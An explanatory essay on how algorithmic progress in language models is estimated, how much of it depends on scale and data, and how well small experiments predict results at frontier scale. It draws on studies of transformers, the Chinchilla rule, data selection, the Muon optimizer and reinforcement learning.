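Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how much models should have improved from being larger and training on more text, then attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Economists measure technological progress in much the same way, as the growth that remains after accounting for increases in capital and labor.

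Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this method to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The evaluations measured loss, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. In simplified notation, their equation is:

loss = a / (N × e^(pt))^α + b / (D × e^(qt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and t is time in years. Algorithmic progress makes each parameter more effective at rate p and each piece of text more effective at rate q. The other letters are constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate of p + q. In the preferred version of the model, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

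Ten years at that rate would make training about 20,000 times as efficient. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put the total efficiency gain implied by this work at 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023 and tried to identify the inventions behind it.

The equation can't show what the gains consisted of, because it has no terms for individual inventions. The rates p and q combine the effects of everything that improved over time, including the quality of the training text. The equation also assumes that progress improves small and large models by the same factor. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents changed over time, and these predicted the data nearly as well, so their data can't rule out that the gains depended on scale.

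Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores on 38 benchmarks into a single measure of capability. It used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same. From the improvement that compute didn't explain, it estimated that the compute needed for a given capability was falling about sixfold a year. This estimate depends heavily on the choice of models. The annual fall is fourfold using the Llama 2 family alone and 20-fold using the Llama 3.1 family alone.

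Anson Ho, who worked on both studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026. His best guess was a tenfold fall per year when post-training (the further training that follows text prediction) is included, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. He also reported a serious objection to his 2024 study, which assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill had argued that correcting this assumption could make the estimated progress as much as nine times slower.

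Ho was also suspicious of the fast estimates because the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't look different enough to support them. The models came out almost six years apart, so tenfold annual progress would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient.

### A few inventions that gained value with scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by testing inventions one at a time. They used a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. They ran ablations, experiments that each removed or replaced one part of the model, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

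Most of the gains were small. Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and moving it from after each layer's main computation to before it gave a 1.87-fold gain. The AdamW optimizer was 1.67 times as efficient as a simpler method. A newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function gave a 1.17-fold gain. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5 percent.

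The changes also improved efficiency less together than their separate gains would suggest. A modern small transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modeling before the transformer, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times. Nearly all of this shortfall comes from four changes made after 2017, which together should have made training 3.55 times as efficient but made it only 1.33 times as efficient.

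Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern transformer suit one another. An old part can therefore do more harm in a new design than it did in its original one, much as a Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T. But the size of the effect depends on how they measure it. When they used individual training runs instead of curves fitted to many runs, the four changes gave 2.7, much closer to the prediction.

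Even with generous allowances for inventions the experiments didn't cover, the total gain at small scale was only about 76-fold. This includes factors of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which run only some parts of the network on each piece of text), 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The 22,000-fold figure is about 290 times larger than this total.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes to see whether the gap closed as models grew. With T as training compute, the curves they fitted were:

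transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × T^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × T^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. Ten times the compute reduces the remaining loss by about 19 percent for a transformer but only 14 percent for an LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. It was 7.9-fold at the smaller of the two scales they compared and 29-fold at the larger, and their curves imply about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017. A transformer without the four later changes improved with compute almost as quickly as the modern one, so those changes seem to help by about the same factor at any scale.

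Another gain that grew with scale came from changing how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Under the Kaplan rule of 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times as big and train it on 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind published in 2022, multiplies both by about 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla rule is right and calculated that switching to it saves little compute at 10²⁰ operations, but gives a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² and more than a 40-fold gain at 10²⁵. It is unclear how many developers followed the Kaplan rule, so the historical gain may have been smaller.

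At 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate of the compute behind a notable model in 2023, the gains were:

| Change | Gain | Share of total gain in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer under the Kaplan rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because gains multiply. The two changes that depend on scale multiply to about 1,300, and ln(1,300) / ln(3,360) is 0.88, which confirms that they account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain, the headline figure. They account for about 72 percent of the full 22,000-fold gain, which exceeds the reconstructed gain by an unexplained factor of 6.5.

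Mixture-of-experts designs may also be scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues gave them a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, with the advantage still growing. A factor of 7 would raise the total to about 11,800 and the scale-dependent share to 97 percent.

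In these results, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline algorithm. If developers keep training the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM appears to rise by about 63 percent a year. But it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so against that baseline there is no progress. Part of the 22,000-fold gain could come from old inventions whose advantage grows as training runs get larger.

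### How far the small experiments can reach

All the models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight V100 chips. To match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations, an LSTM would need about 1,300 times as many, or 1.7 × 10²⁵. That is more than a hundred million times the number used in the study's largest LSTM run.

Extrapolating the curves this far greatly magnifies small errors in them. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their close agreement with the earlier estimate could therefore be partly luck. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain, measured in logarithms, is more reliable than the figure of 3,360 because it held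 in every case they tested.

The comparison also relies on a single LSTM design with one layer. A two-layer version did worse, so the one-layer design wasn't just a weak baseline. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and haven't put similar effort into LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might improve faster with compute, which would shrink the transformer's advantage at large scale.

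These experiments show that the transformer's advantage grew with scale within the range tested, which alone is a problem for any estimate that assumes a fixed gain. Cunningham and colleagues go further and write that the experiments show "conclusively" that algorithmic progress has favored large scales, which is too strong a claim for such a long extrapolation.

### Discovering a method and benefiting from it

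*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Chicago team whose work Epoch AI cited in support of testing at scale, similarly distinguishes compute-independent from compute-dependent innovations. A compute-independent innovation gives similar gains at low and high compute, while a compute-dependent one helps a lot at high compute but helps little or even hurts at low compute. The compute-independent group includes rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order), layer normalization and FlashAttention (a faster way to carry out the transformer's main calculation). The compute-dependent group includes the transformer itself, mixture-of-experts designs and sparse attention.

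The compute-dependent innovations are mostly the bigger ones. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain for the transformer, about sevenfold for mixture of experts, and five- to sevenfold for sparse attention. They classify sparse attention as compute-dependent on indirect grounds, because it helps most with very long texts, which usually take a lot of compute to work with.

They tested this classification on nanoGPT models of two sizes. The compute-independent methods together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse, while the larger model performed about the same as the baseline. This trend fits their classification, but the experiments never reached a scale where a compute-dependent method clearly beat the baseline.

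Sanderson and colleagues label innovations by the scale of compute at which they help, not by how much compute it takes to find them. They note that researchers may often discover compute-dependent methods in small experiments. Epoch AI's summary, that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop, is a different claim, and only that claim bears directly on experimental compute. If a method takes little compute to find but needs large training runs to be useful, more researchers can find it without more chips for experiments, and training compute then limits how much the lab gains.

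In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it takes to discover algorithmic innovations. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where he could, he added up the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100 chips.

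The transformer took little compute to test. Its inventors trained all the models in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight P100 chips, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. At full speed, one H100 could do that much arithmetic in about 11 hours. A rival translation system cited by Sanderson and colleagues took about 30 times as much compute to train as all the transformer experiments combined. The largest algorithmic gain in the historical record therefore didn't require a frontier-scale experiment, even by the standards of its time.

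The transformer's advantage was visible even in small models. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, a modern transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at around 10¹⁵ operations, which an H100 can perform in about a second. An innovation can gain value with scale and still look good in a tiny test, though the nanoGPT results suggest that others may not.

Chinchilla took much more compute. DeepMind trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, to work out the new scaling rule. It then confirmed the rule with a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, that run alone took about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly 15,000 times the compute used for the transformer paper.

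But the final run was a demonstration, and some of the earlier ones might have been avoidable. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traced Kaplan's mistake to using small models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and using the same warm-up period for every run. More careful analysis could have fixed the last two with little extra compute. At 10²⁰ operations, models built under the two rules perform about equally well, so comparing them would have revealed little. A lab needed either larger runs or better analysis of small ones, so labor could partly replace compute.

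Barnett's catalog also shows that the number of operations can understate how much hardware an innovation needed. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations, because they changed how chips carry out a calculation without changing the result. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, required a cluster with the capacity of about 50 H100s, though only for short tests.

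Among innovations that took substantial compute, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year. Compute for frontier training runs grew faster, so these experiments shrank relative to those runs. This counts against the view that progress depends on near-frontier experiments, at least for the first stage of discovery.

However, the catalog leaves out most of the compute a lab uses for research. It omits failed ideas, the earlier work behind each innovation, and other teams' tests of whether a method still worked in larger models. If only 2 percent of ideas succeed, as in the earlier example, and each takes about the same compute to test, finding one that works takes on average 50 times the compute of its own experiment. Barnett calls his figures a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but he notes that they might have managed with less if compute had been scarce. He also left out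 post-training and the secret methods of closed labs.

More compute can make a discovery easier even when the discovery doesn't strictly require it. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the transformer before 2026. Someone who then built a bad version at large scale might get a 100-fold gain over an LSTM instead of a 1,000-fold gain, and would still notice it immediately. At small scale, the same version might lose to a well-tuned LSTM. Larger tests and better research taste can therefore partly substitute for each other in recognizing innovations whose benefits depend on scale.

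### How better algorithms could stall

Two simple models from Cunningham and colleagues show why it matters whether a method needs large training runs to be useful. In both, C is AI capabilities, A is the quality of a lab's algorithms and T is training compute. The usual assumption is:

C = A × T

Their extreme alternative is:

C = min(A, T) × T

In the alternative, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Beyond that, the lab knows methods that its training runs are too small to exploit. If both start at 10, the results are:

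| Change | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Algorithms twice as good | 200 | 100 |
| Twice the training compute | 200 | 200 |
| Both | 400 | 400 |

With training compute fixed at 10, capabilities in the right-hand column cannot exceed 100. A lab could automate its research and improve its algorithms a thousandfold, but gain nothing from the improvement until it had more chips. This bottleneck is separate from a shortage of experimental compute, because it would remain even if AI researchers could find perfect algorithms without running any tests.

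In the alternative model, growth in compute can also be mistaken for algorithmic progress. Suppose A is already 1,000 and stays there while T grows from 10 to 100. Capabilities rise from 100 to 10,000. An observer who assumes that C = A × T will divide capabilities by compute and wrongly conclude that algorithms improved tenfold.

The history probably falls between the two models. On the curves Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in training compute. Fixing the size of training runs would have stopped that growth without removing the advantage the transformer already had. A lab with fixed compute could still gain immediately from an equally good new invention. But to keep progressing, it would have to keep finding such inventions, because the old ones would no longer become more valuable.

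One reply, mentioned earlier, is that labs found methods suited to large scales because they were scaling up. Cunningham and colleagues support it by arguing that researchers have little reason to look for algorithms they can't run, and no way to check them. They use this to explain why nobody is in the position of knowing how to build superintelligence but lacking the chips. In the alternative model's terms, A rarely gets far ahead of T because people direct their research toward the compute they have or expect to get soon.

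Chinchilla fits this reply well, since it answered a question that mattered mainly to people building bigger models. The transformer fits less well. Its inventors were working on translation with eight chips, and they got a large gain on that hardware. But its design also lets many chips work in parallel, which helps explain why labs adopted it as they scaled up. The reply shows that history doesn't prove a limit, but it gives no evidence that equally large gains can be found at fixed compute.

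Past progress may also be a poor guide because training runs are now much larger. Forethought points out that each increase in scale may open up methods that were useless before, so researchers today might have more good inventions within reach than those who worked with the small runs of 2017. Scale-dependence could therefore make future progress on a fixed stock of chips faster than the old estimates implied. It could also make progress slower, which is the simplest forecast if past progress at constant compute was slower than people thought.

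### The contribution of better data

Better training data, rather than new architectures or larger training runs, may be the main source of recent gains. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the term "algorithmic progress" hides the importance of training data. His best example compares Qwen3, an Alibaba model from 2025, with Meta's older Llama 2. He considers their architectures and training methods practically identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's larger dataset, which is much closer to the tasks used to test models.

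Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic (AI-written) mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Labs also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write problems and worked answers, and they build imitation websites and computer systems in which agents can practice. Millidge estimated that two of the main suppliers of human-made data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had about $1 billion in revenue.

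He admits that he presents no detailed evidence and relies on experience in the field. He does think algorithms improved, and lists reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers as a major advance, though one that depended on data, and the Muon optimizer as a possible minor one. To settle the question, he proposes training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute.

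In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this experiment. They chose a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, whose creators trained a classifier to select useful text. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

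Better data raised compute efficiency 12-fold, and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. On a log scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the product of the two gains. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores.

Their compute figures are harder to reconcile with the two gains being independent. Multiplying the gains predicts a 44-fold improvement over six years, but changing both together gave only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Once the model had the 2025 data, the better recipe added a factor of about 1.25. As in the experiments on small transformers, multiplying separately measured gains greatly overstated the total.

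The result seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who allowed at most a factor of 3 for data and left it out of their main total, but their experiments couldn't measure gains from better data because they compared models trained on the same dataset. They also measured loss, which is hard to compare between datasets because some text is easier to predict. A benchmark avoids that problem, but models score higher on it when their training data resembles its questions. In Patel and Han's tests, models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did worse than models trained on OpenWebText, perhaps because little of that material helps with simple questions about ordinary English.

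Large models may also benefit less from carefully selected text, because they can learn from a much bigger and messier collection, whereas a small model has little room for useless text. Filtering too strictly could even hurt them by forcing a lab to train on the same text dozens of times. Better recipes may have helped more than their 3.7-fold gain suggests, because many of them keep long training runs from failing, which matters little in a test this small. Patel and Han therefore don't conclude that work on models was unimportant.

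Data could still help explain why some estimates of recent progress are so high. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain that more easily than inventions that need larger training runs. But some of this gain may come from not counting all the compute used. DistilBERT, an early model trained on the outputs of a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities and took about 3 percent of the compute to train. It looks about 30 times as efficient only if the compute used to train the larger model is left out.

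Whether labor or compute limits progress depends partly on the type of data. Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment were selections from the same archive of web pages, and researchers can improve a fixed archive only so far. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect better filtering to be a one-time gain, but they think labs could keep expanding the supply of post-training data, partly by having AI help design practice tasks. Abundant AI labor would then be useful even if training runs stopped growing.

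Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, noted that many past improvements in pretraining data look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error. These researchers could propose a filter, train a model on the filtered data and keep the filter if the model improved. Such a search would still need experimental compute, because every candidate dataset requires a training run. If small models benefit from careful data selection much more than large ones do, some of those runs would have to be large.

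## Whether small experiments predict results at frontier scale

Testing candidate datasets on small models saves compute only if large models would rank the datasets in the same order, and the same condition applies to every idea that a lab tests below full size. If runs at a thousandth of frontier compute are reliable, a lab can run a thousand tests with the compute of one frontier run, which will keep many additional researchers busy. Most of those researchers will have to wait for compute if only runs a third as large as the frontier run are reliable.

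Labs can tolerate some unreliability in small tests by testing in stages. Suppose a lab tries 1,000 ideas at a thousandth of frontier compute, repeats the best 30 at a thirtieth, and runs the winner at full size. The search uses as much compute as three frontier runs. If an idea looks good in the small test but fails in the medium one, the lab wastes a thirtieth of a frontier run's compute. It loses more by dropping an idea that looks bad in the small test but would have helped at full size, because nobody tries that idea again. Staged testing is therefore riskiest for scale-dependent innovations, although the transformer, the most valuable of them, looked good even in tiny tests.

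### Ladders, curves and settings

Researchers usually start with a ladder, a series of models of increasing size that they train in the same way. They then fit a curve to the final losses and extend it to the size they care about. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use this common form:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

L is the loss and C is training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and α describe how quickly the loss falls toward E. A second, S-shaped curve converts the loss into a benchmark score.

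In this invented example, a lab compares two training recipes at three compute scales and wants to know which will do better at 10²⁴ operations, a thousand times the largest scale tested.

| Training compute (operations) | Loss with old recipe | Loss with new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 3.05 | 3.12 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.80 | 2.84 |
| 10²¹ | 2.60 | 2.61 |
| 10²⁴ (predicted) | 2.21 | 2.14 |

Under the formula, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a fixed fraction of the previous reduction. The old recipe's loss falls by 0.25 and then by 0.20, so the fraction is 0.8. The next three reductions should be 0.16, 0.13 and 0.10, which brings the loss to 2.21. The new recipe's loss falls by 0.28 and then by 0.23, a fraction of 0.82, which gives 2.14 by the same calculation. The new recipe should therefore have the lower loss at full size, even though it had the higher loss in all three tests.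 Each recipe's three tests together used about 1/900 as much compute as the full run.

But this prediction is fragile. If chance had made the new recipe's last loss 2.62 instead of 2.61, its predicted loss would be 2.20 and its lead would almost disappear. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, but that forecast was for a single recipe. Choosing between two recipes requires predicting the difference between their losses, which is much smaller than either loss.

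Labs also have to extrapolate hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before a run. The most important is usually the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. Its best value often changes with model size, and a badly chosen value can make a good idea look useless. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues introduced μTransfer, which adjusts a network's starting weights and learning rates according to its width, so that the best settings for a narrow network remain the best for a wide one. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The tuning used about 7 percent as much compute as training the large model. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) extends this approach to mixture-of-experts models, again checking it on small runs first.

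The alternative is to let the best settings change and predict where they will go. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, did this for eleven optimizers. They first varied each setting separately in six combinations of model size and amount of training text. This showed which settings needed retuning as models grew, and they tuned only those in six more combinations. For Muon, only the learning rate needed it. They then fitted a curve to the best values:

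h = α × N^(−A) × D^(−B) + β

Here h is the best value of a setting, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, fitted separately for each setting. A full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters tested the curve. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found in the search. That is accurate, but the largest model used to fit the curve already had 520 million parameters.

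### Choosing training data

The most thorough public test of small experiments, by Magnusson and colleagues, compared training datasets. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each combination. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better at a small size also did better at 1 billion parameters. Results at 150 million parameters predicted the better dataset about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so a 150-million-parameter run takes about 2 percent of the compute of a billion-parameter run.

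Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several model sizes, and none did better for the compute it used than ranking the datasets at one size. One reason may be that extending a curve magnifies the noise in each point, as the example above suggests. The noise in these experiments was considerable. For some datasets, scores on most tasks varied between identical billion-parameter runs with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points.

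Predictability varied greatly by benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models trained with 0.001 percent of the target compute gave useful rankings. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than chance until the test runs were as large as the target models. Small models fail nearly all programming problems, whichever dataset they train on, so counting correct answers does little to separate the datasets. Magnusson and colleagues therefore measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer. With such measures, five benchmarks, including two programming tests, became more than 80 percent predictable from 0.01 percent of the target compute.

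Some abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large models can be seen in small ones if researchers measure them differently. Others remain surprising. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't predict every ability of GPT-4, which did well on one task on which earlier models had done worse as they got larger.

The billion-parameter target model is also small. Training it took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. By the usual approximation, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, took about 16,000 times as many. The experiments therefore can't show whether strict filtering still helps at the frontier.

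### What happened to Muon's advantage

The Muon optimizer went from a model with 124 million parameters to models with over a trillion, a notable success for small experiments. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 5.7 trillion tokens as an intermediate step. DeepSeek then used Muon for most of the weights in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

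Adoption shows that Muon works at this scale, but not how much of the original 1.35-fold gain remains, because labs have little reason to train a trillion-parameter model twice just to compare optimizers. In controlled tests, Wen and colleagues found that the best optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW at 130 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. Many earlier claims of a twofold gain came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied set of GPT-3 settings made AdamW up to twice as fast.

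NVIDIA's results on larger models don't fit the pessimistic prediction. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* reports that Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW on mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion parameters. The larger Muon model averaged 63.5 on programming tests, against 59.0 for AdamW, but scored lower in mathematics, at 80.8 against 84.0. These results may not contradict Wen and colleagues, because NVIDIA processed at least 25 million tokens per training step, about 50 times as many as in a typical run from that study. Muon works well with very large batches, unlike AdamW. Labs use large batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so a researcher with a few chips could easily miss one of Muon's main advantages.

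*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) traced the shrinking gain to weight decay, the steady shrinking of the weights during training. In modern networks, the overall size of many weight matrices hardly affects the output, so what matters is how fast their direction changes. Weight decay controls this speed only indirectly. The paper's method, Hyperball, fixes the size of each matrix and of each update, so that the learning rate controls the speed directly. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 percent more efficient than AdamW, compared with about 10 percent for ordinary Muon. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

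In the public NanoGPT contest's small-scale optimizer comparison, tuned Muon reached the target loss in 3,325 steps, and Muon with Hyperball took the same number. A lab that relied on this test alone would probably have dropped Hyperball.

*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a different change to Muon's weight decay. Comparisons that did not tune each method separately overstated the benefit about tenfold, but the small benefit that remained grew with model size. This trend is based on only three sizes, the largest with 94 million parameters, and the paper warns against extrapolating from it.

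Even a large test can mislead a lab if it stops too soon. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that, with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than models trained with Muon. Larger models reached this point with fewer tokens per parameter. A lab that measured only pretraining loss would have picked the wrong optimizer.

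Counting training steps can also be misleading, since Muon needs more computation per step. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares the two optimizers on image-generation models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon's advantage per step persisted at every size, but the extra computation canceled some or all of the time saved. A faster implementation could recover that time, so the result depends on engineering as well as the algorithm.

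### New designs and sudden instability

Researchers have known for years that the benefits of changing a network's design may not carry over to new settings. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google retested many published modifications of the transformer and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. The modifications mainly failed to transfer between codebases and tasks, rather than between model sizes. In 2022, Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures at a range of sizes and found that the best one changed with scale.

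Gains can change a lot even between two small models. Sanderson and colleagues measured their 3.5-fold combined gain from compute-independent methods in a network with about 50 million parameters. The same methods gave only a 1.8-fold gain in their larger network, which had about 110 million. However, they stopped every run well before the models had finished learning, so these figures may partly reflect how quickly the models learned early in training.

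Instability is harder to predict than a gradual change in efficiency, because a run may show no sign of trouble until it passes some threshold. NVIDIA encountered this with SOAP, an optimizer that keeps statistics about past adjustments and updates them only every few steps. The outdated statistics caused oscillations that died away in a model with 621 million parameters, but made training fail completely in a model with 8 billion. Updating the statistics at every step with the latest data solved the problem.

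Adding layers can also cause problems that don't appear in smaller models. DeepSeek wanted to use hyper-connections, which carry several parallel streams of information from layer to layer, but training often became unstable in models with many layers. If each layer amplifies a signal by 5 percent, 12 layers amplify it 1.8-fold, while the 61 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would amplify it about 20-fold. DeepSeek restricted how the streams mix so that mixing can't amplify the signal, however many layers there are. It could establish this mathematically, which reduced the need for large test runs.

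DeepSeek understood another problem less well. Its models had sudden jumps in loss, which the engineers linked to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. Going back to an earlier point in the run helped only temporarily. Using slightly older weights to decide which experts handle each token worked, as did capping the extreme values. *DeepSeek-V4* describes why these changes worked as an open question. Without an explanation, the lab has little basis for predicting whether they will work in a model ten times as large.

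### Reinforcement learning and long tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Until recently, researchers had no standard way to predict how a method would perform with more compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one, mostly on mathematics problems and a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted this curve:

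R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is its starting score. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, M is the compute needed to get halfway there, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, the curve matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 matched the results up to 45,000. But these forecasts extend a run on the same model by a factor of two or three, far short of a thousandfold extrapolation, and they don't show that a small model's results predict what a large one will learn.

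Khatri and colleagues also found that early results can favor the wrong method, because methods differ in their ceilings as well as their speed. Suppose two methods both start at 20 percent and B is 1. One has a ceiling of 52 percent and gets halfway there from its starting score after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 61 percent and takes 3,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. The method with the lower ceiling leads until about 6,100 GPU-hours. The two ceilings are from a real comparison, in which more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Larger batches also slowed early progress but led to better final scores. Fitting the whole curve can reveal such differences before the curves cross, but some choices became unstable only after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

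Khatri and colleagues left agents and tasks with many steps to future work. Small experiments will probably be least useful there, because small models rarely complete long tasks. Their training method ignores any problem on which all attempts get the same score, because the model can't learn from comparing them. If a small model succeeds at a task once in 1,000 tries and makes 16 attempts at each task, about 98 percent of tasks will yield no successes. A good training method and a bad one would then look the same. A lab can use shorter tasks instead, but it has to assume that what helps with an hour's work also helps with a week's. It can also test on a large model for a short time, but that is no longer a small experiment.

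### Which research small tests serve best

Small tests work best for kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a network's calculations on a chip. Engineers can check that a new kernel gives the same results as the old one and then time it, usually without training a model. But the size of the gain can vary with the size of the network. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, FlashAttention cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller network (a 1.3-fold speed-up) and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one (1.5-fold).

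The other areas are harder to rank, and the entry for agents relies on reasoning more than on experiments.

| Research area | Usefulness of small tests | Main way they mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Very high | Speed depends on model size and on how chips share the work |
| Data selection | High in public tests up to 1 billion parameters | Large models may need more text and less filtering |
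| Optimizers | Moderate, with careful tuning | Gains change with model size, batch size and amount of data |
| Architecture | Uneven | Some designs help only at scale or become unstable there |
| Reinforcement learning | High within a run, uncertain across model sizes | Methods with low ceilings can lead early |
| Long-horizon agent skills | Probably low | Small models fail whichever method the lab uses |

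A single elasticity of substitution for all AI research hides these differences. More researchers could write and test many more kernels on today's chips, while work on long-horizon agents might soon run short of experimental compute. Research may also be shifting toward areas where small tests are less predictive, since labs now put much more compute into reinforcement learning than they did a few years ago.

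### Whether better researchers could extrapolate further

Work on Muon and data selection suggests that researchers can raise the multiplier for learning from smaller runs, which Whitfill and Wu hold constant. Magnusson and colleagues got more information from the same small models by scoring them differently. Hyperball came from a theory about weight decay, and it also made settings more predictable. With Hyperball, the best learning rate changed by a factor of about 1.4 as researchers made networks wider or deeper, compared with 2 to 4 for the usual methods.

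Researchers can also look for quantities inside small models that change predictably with size. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tracks the matrices that the Muon optimizer orthogonalizes, in models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Muon approximates this step, and the measurements help predict how accurate the approximation must be in a larger model. A lab could learn this from small models before a large run goes wrong.

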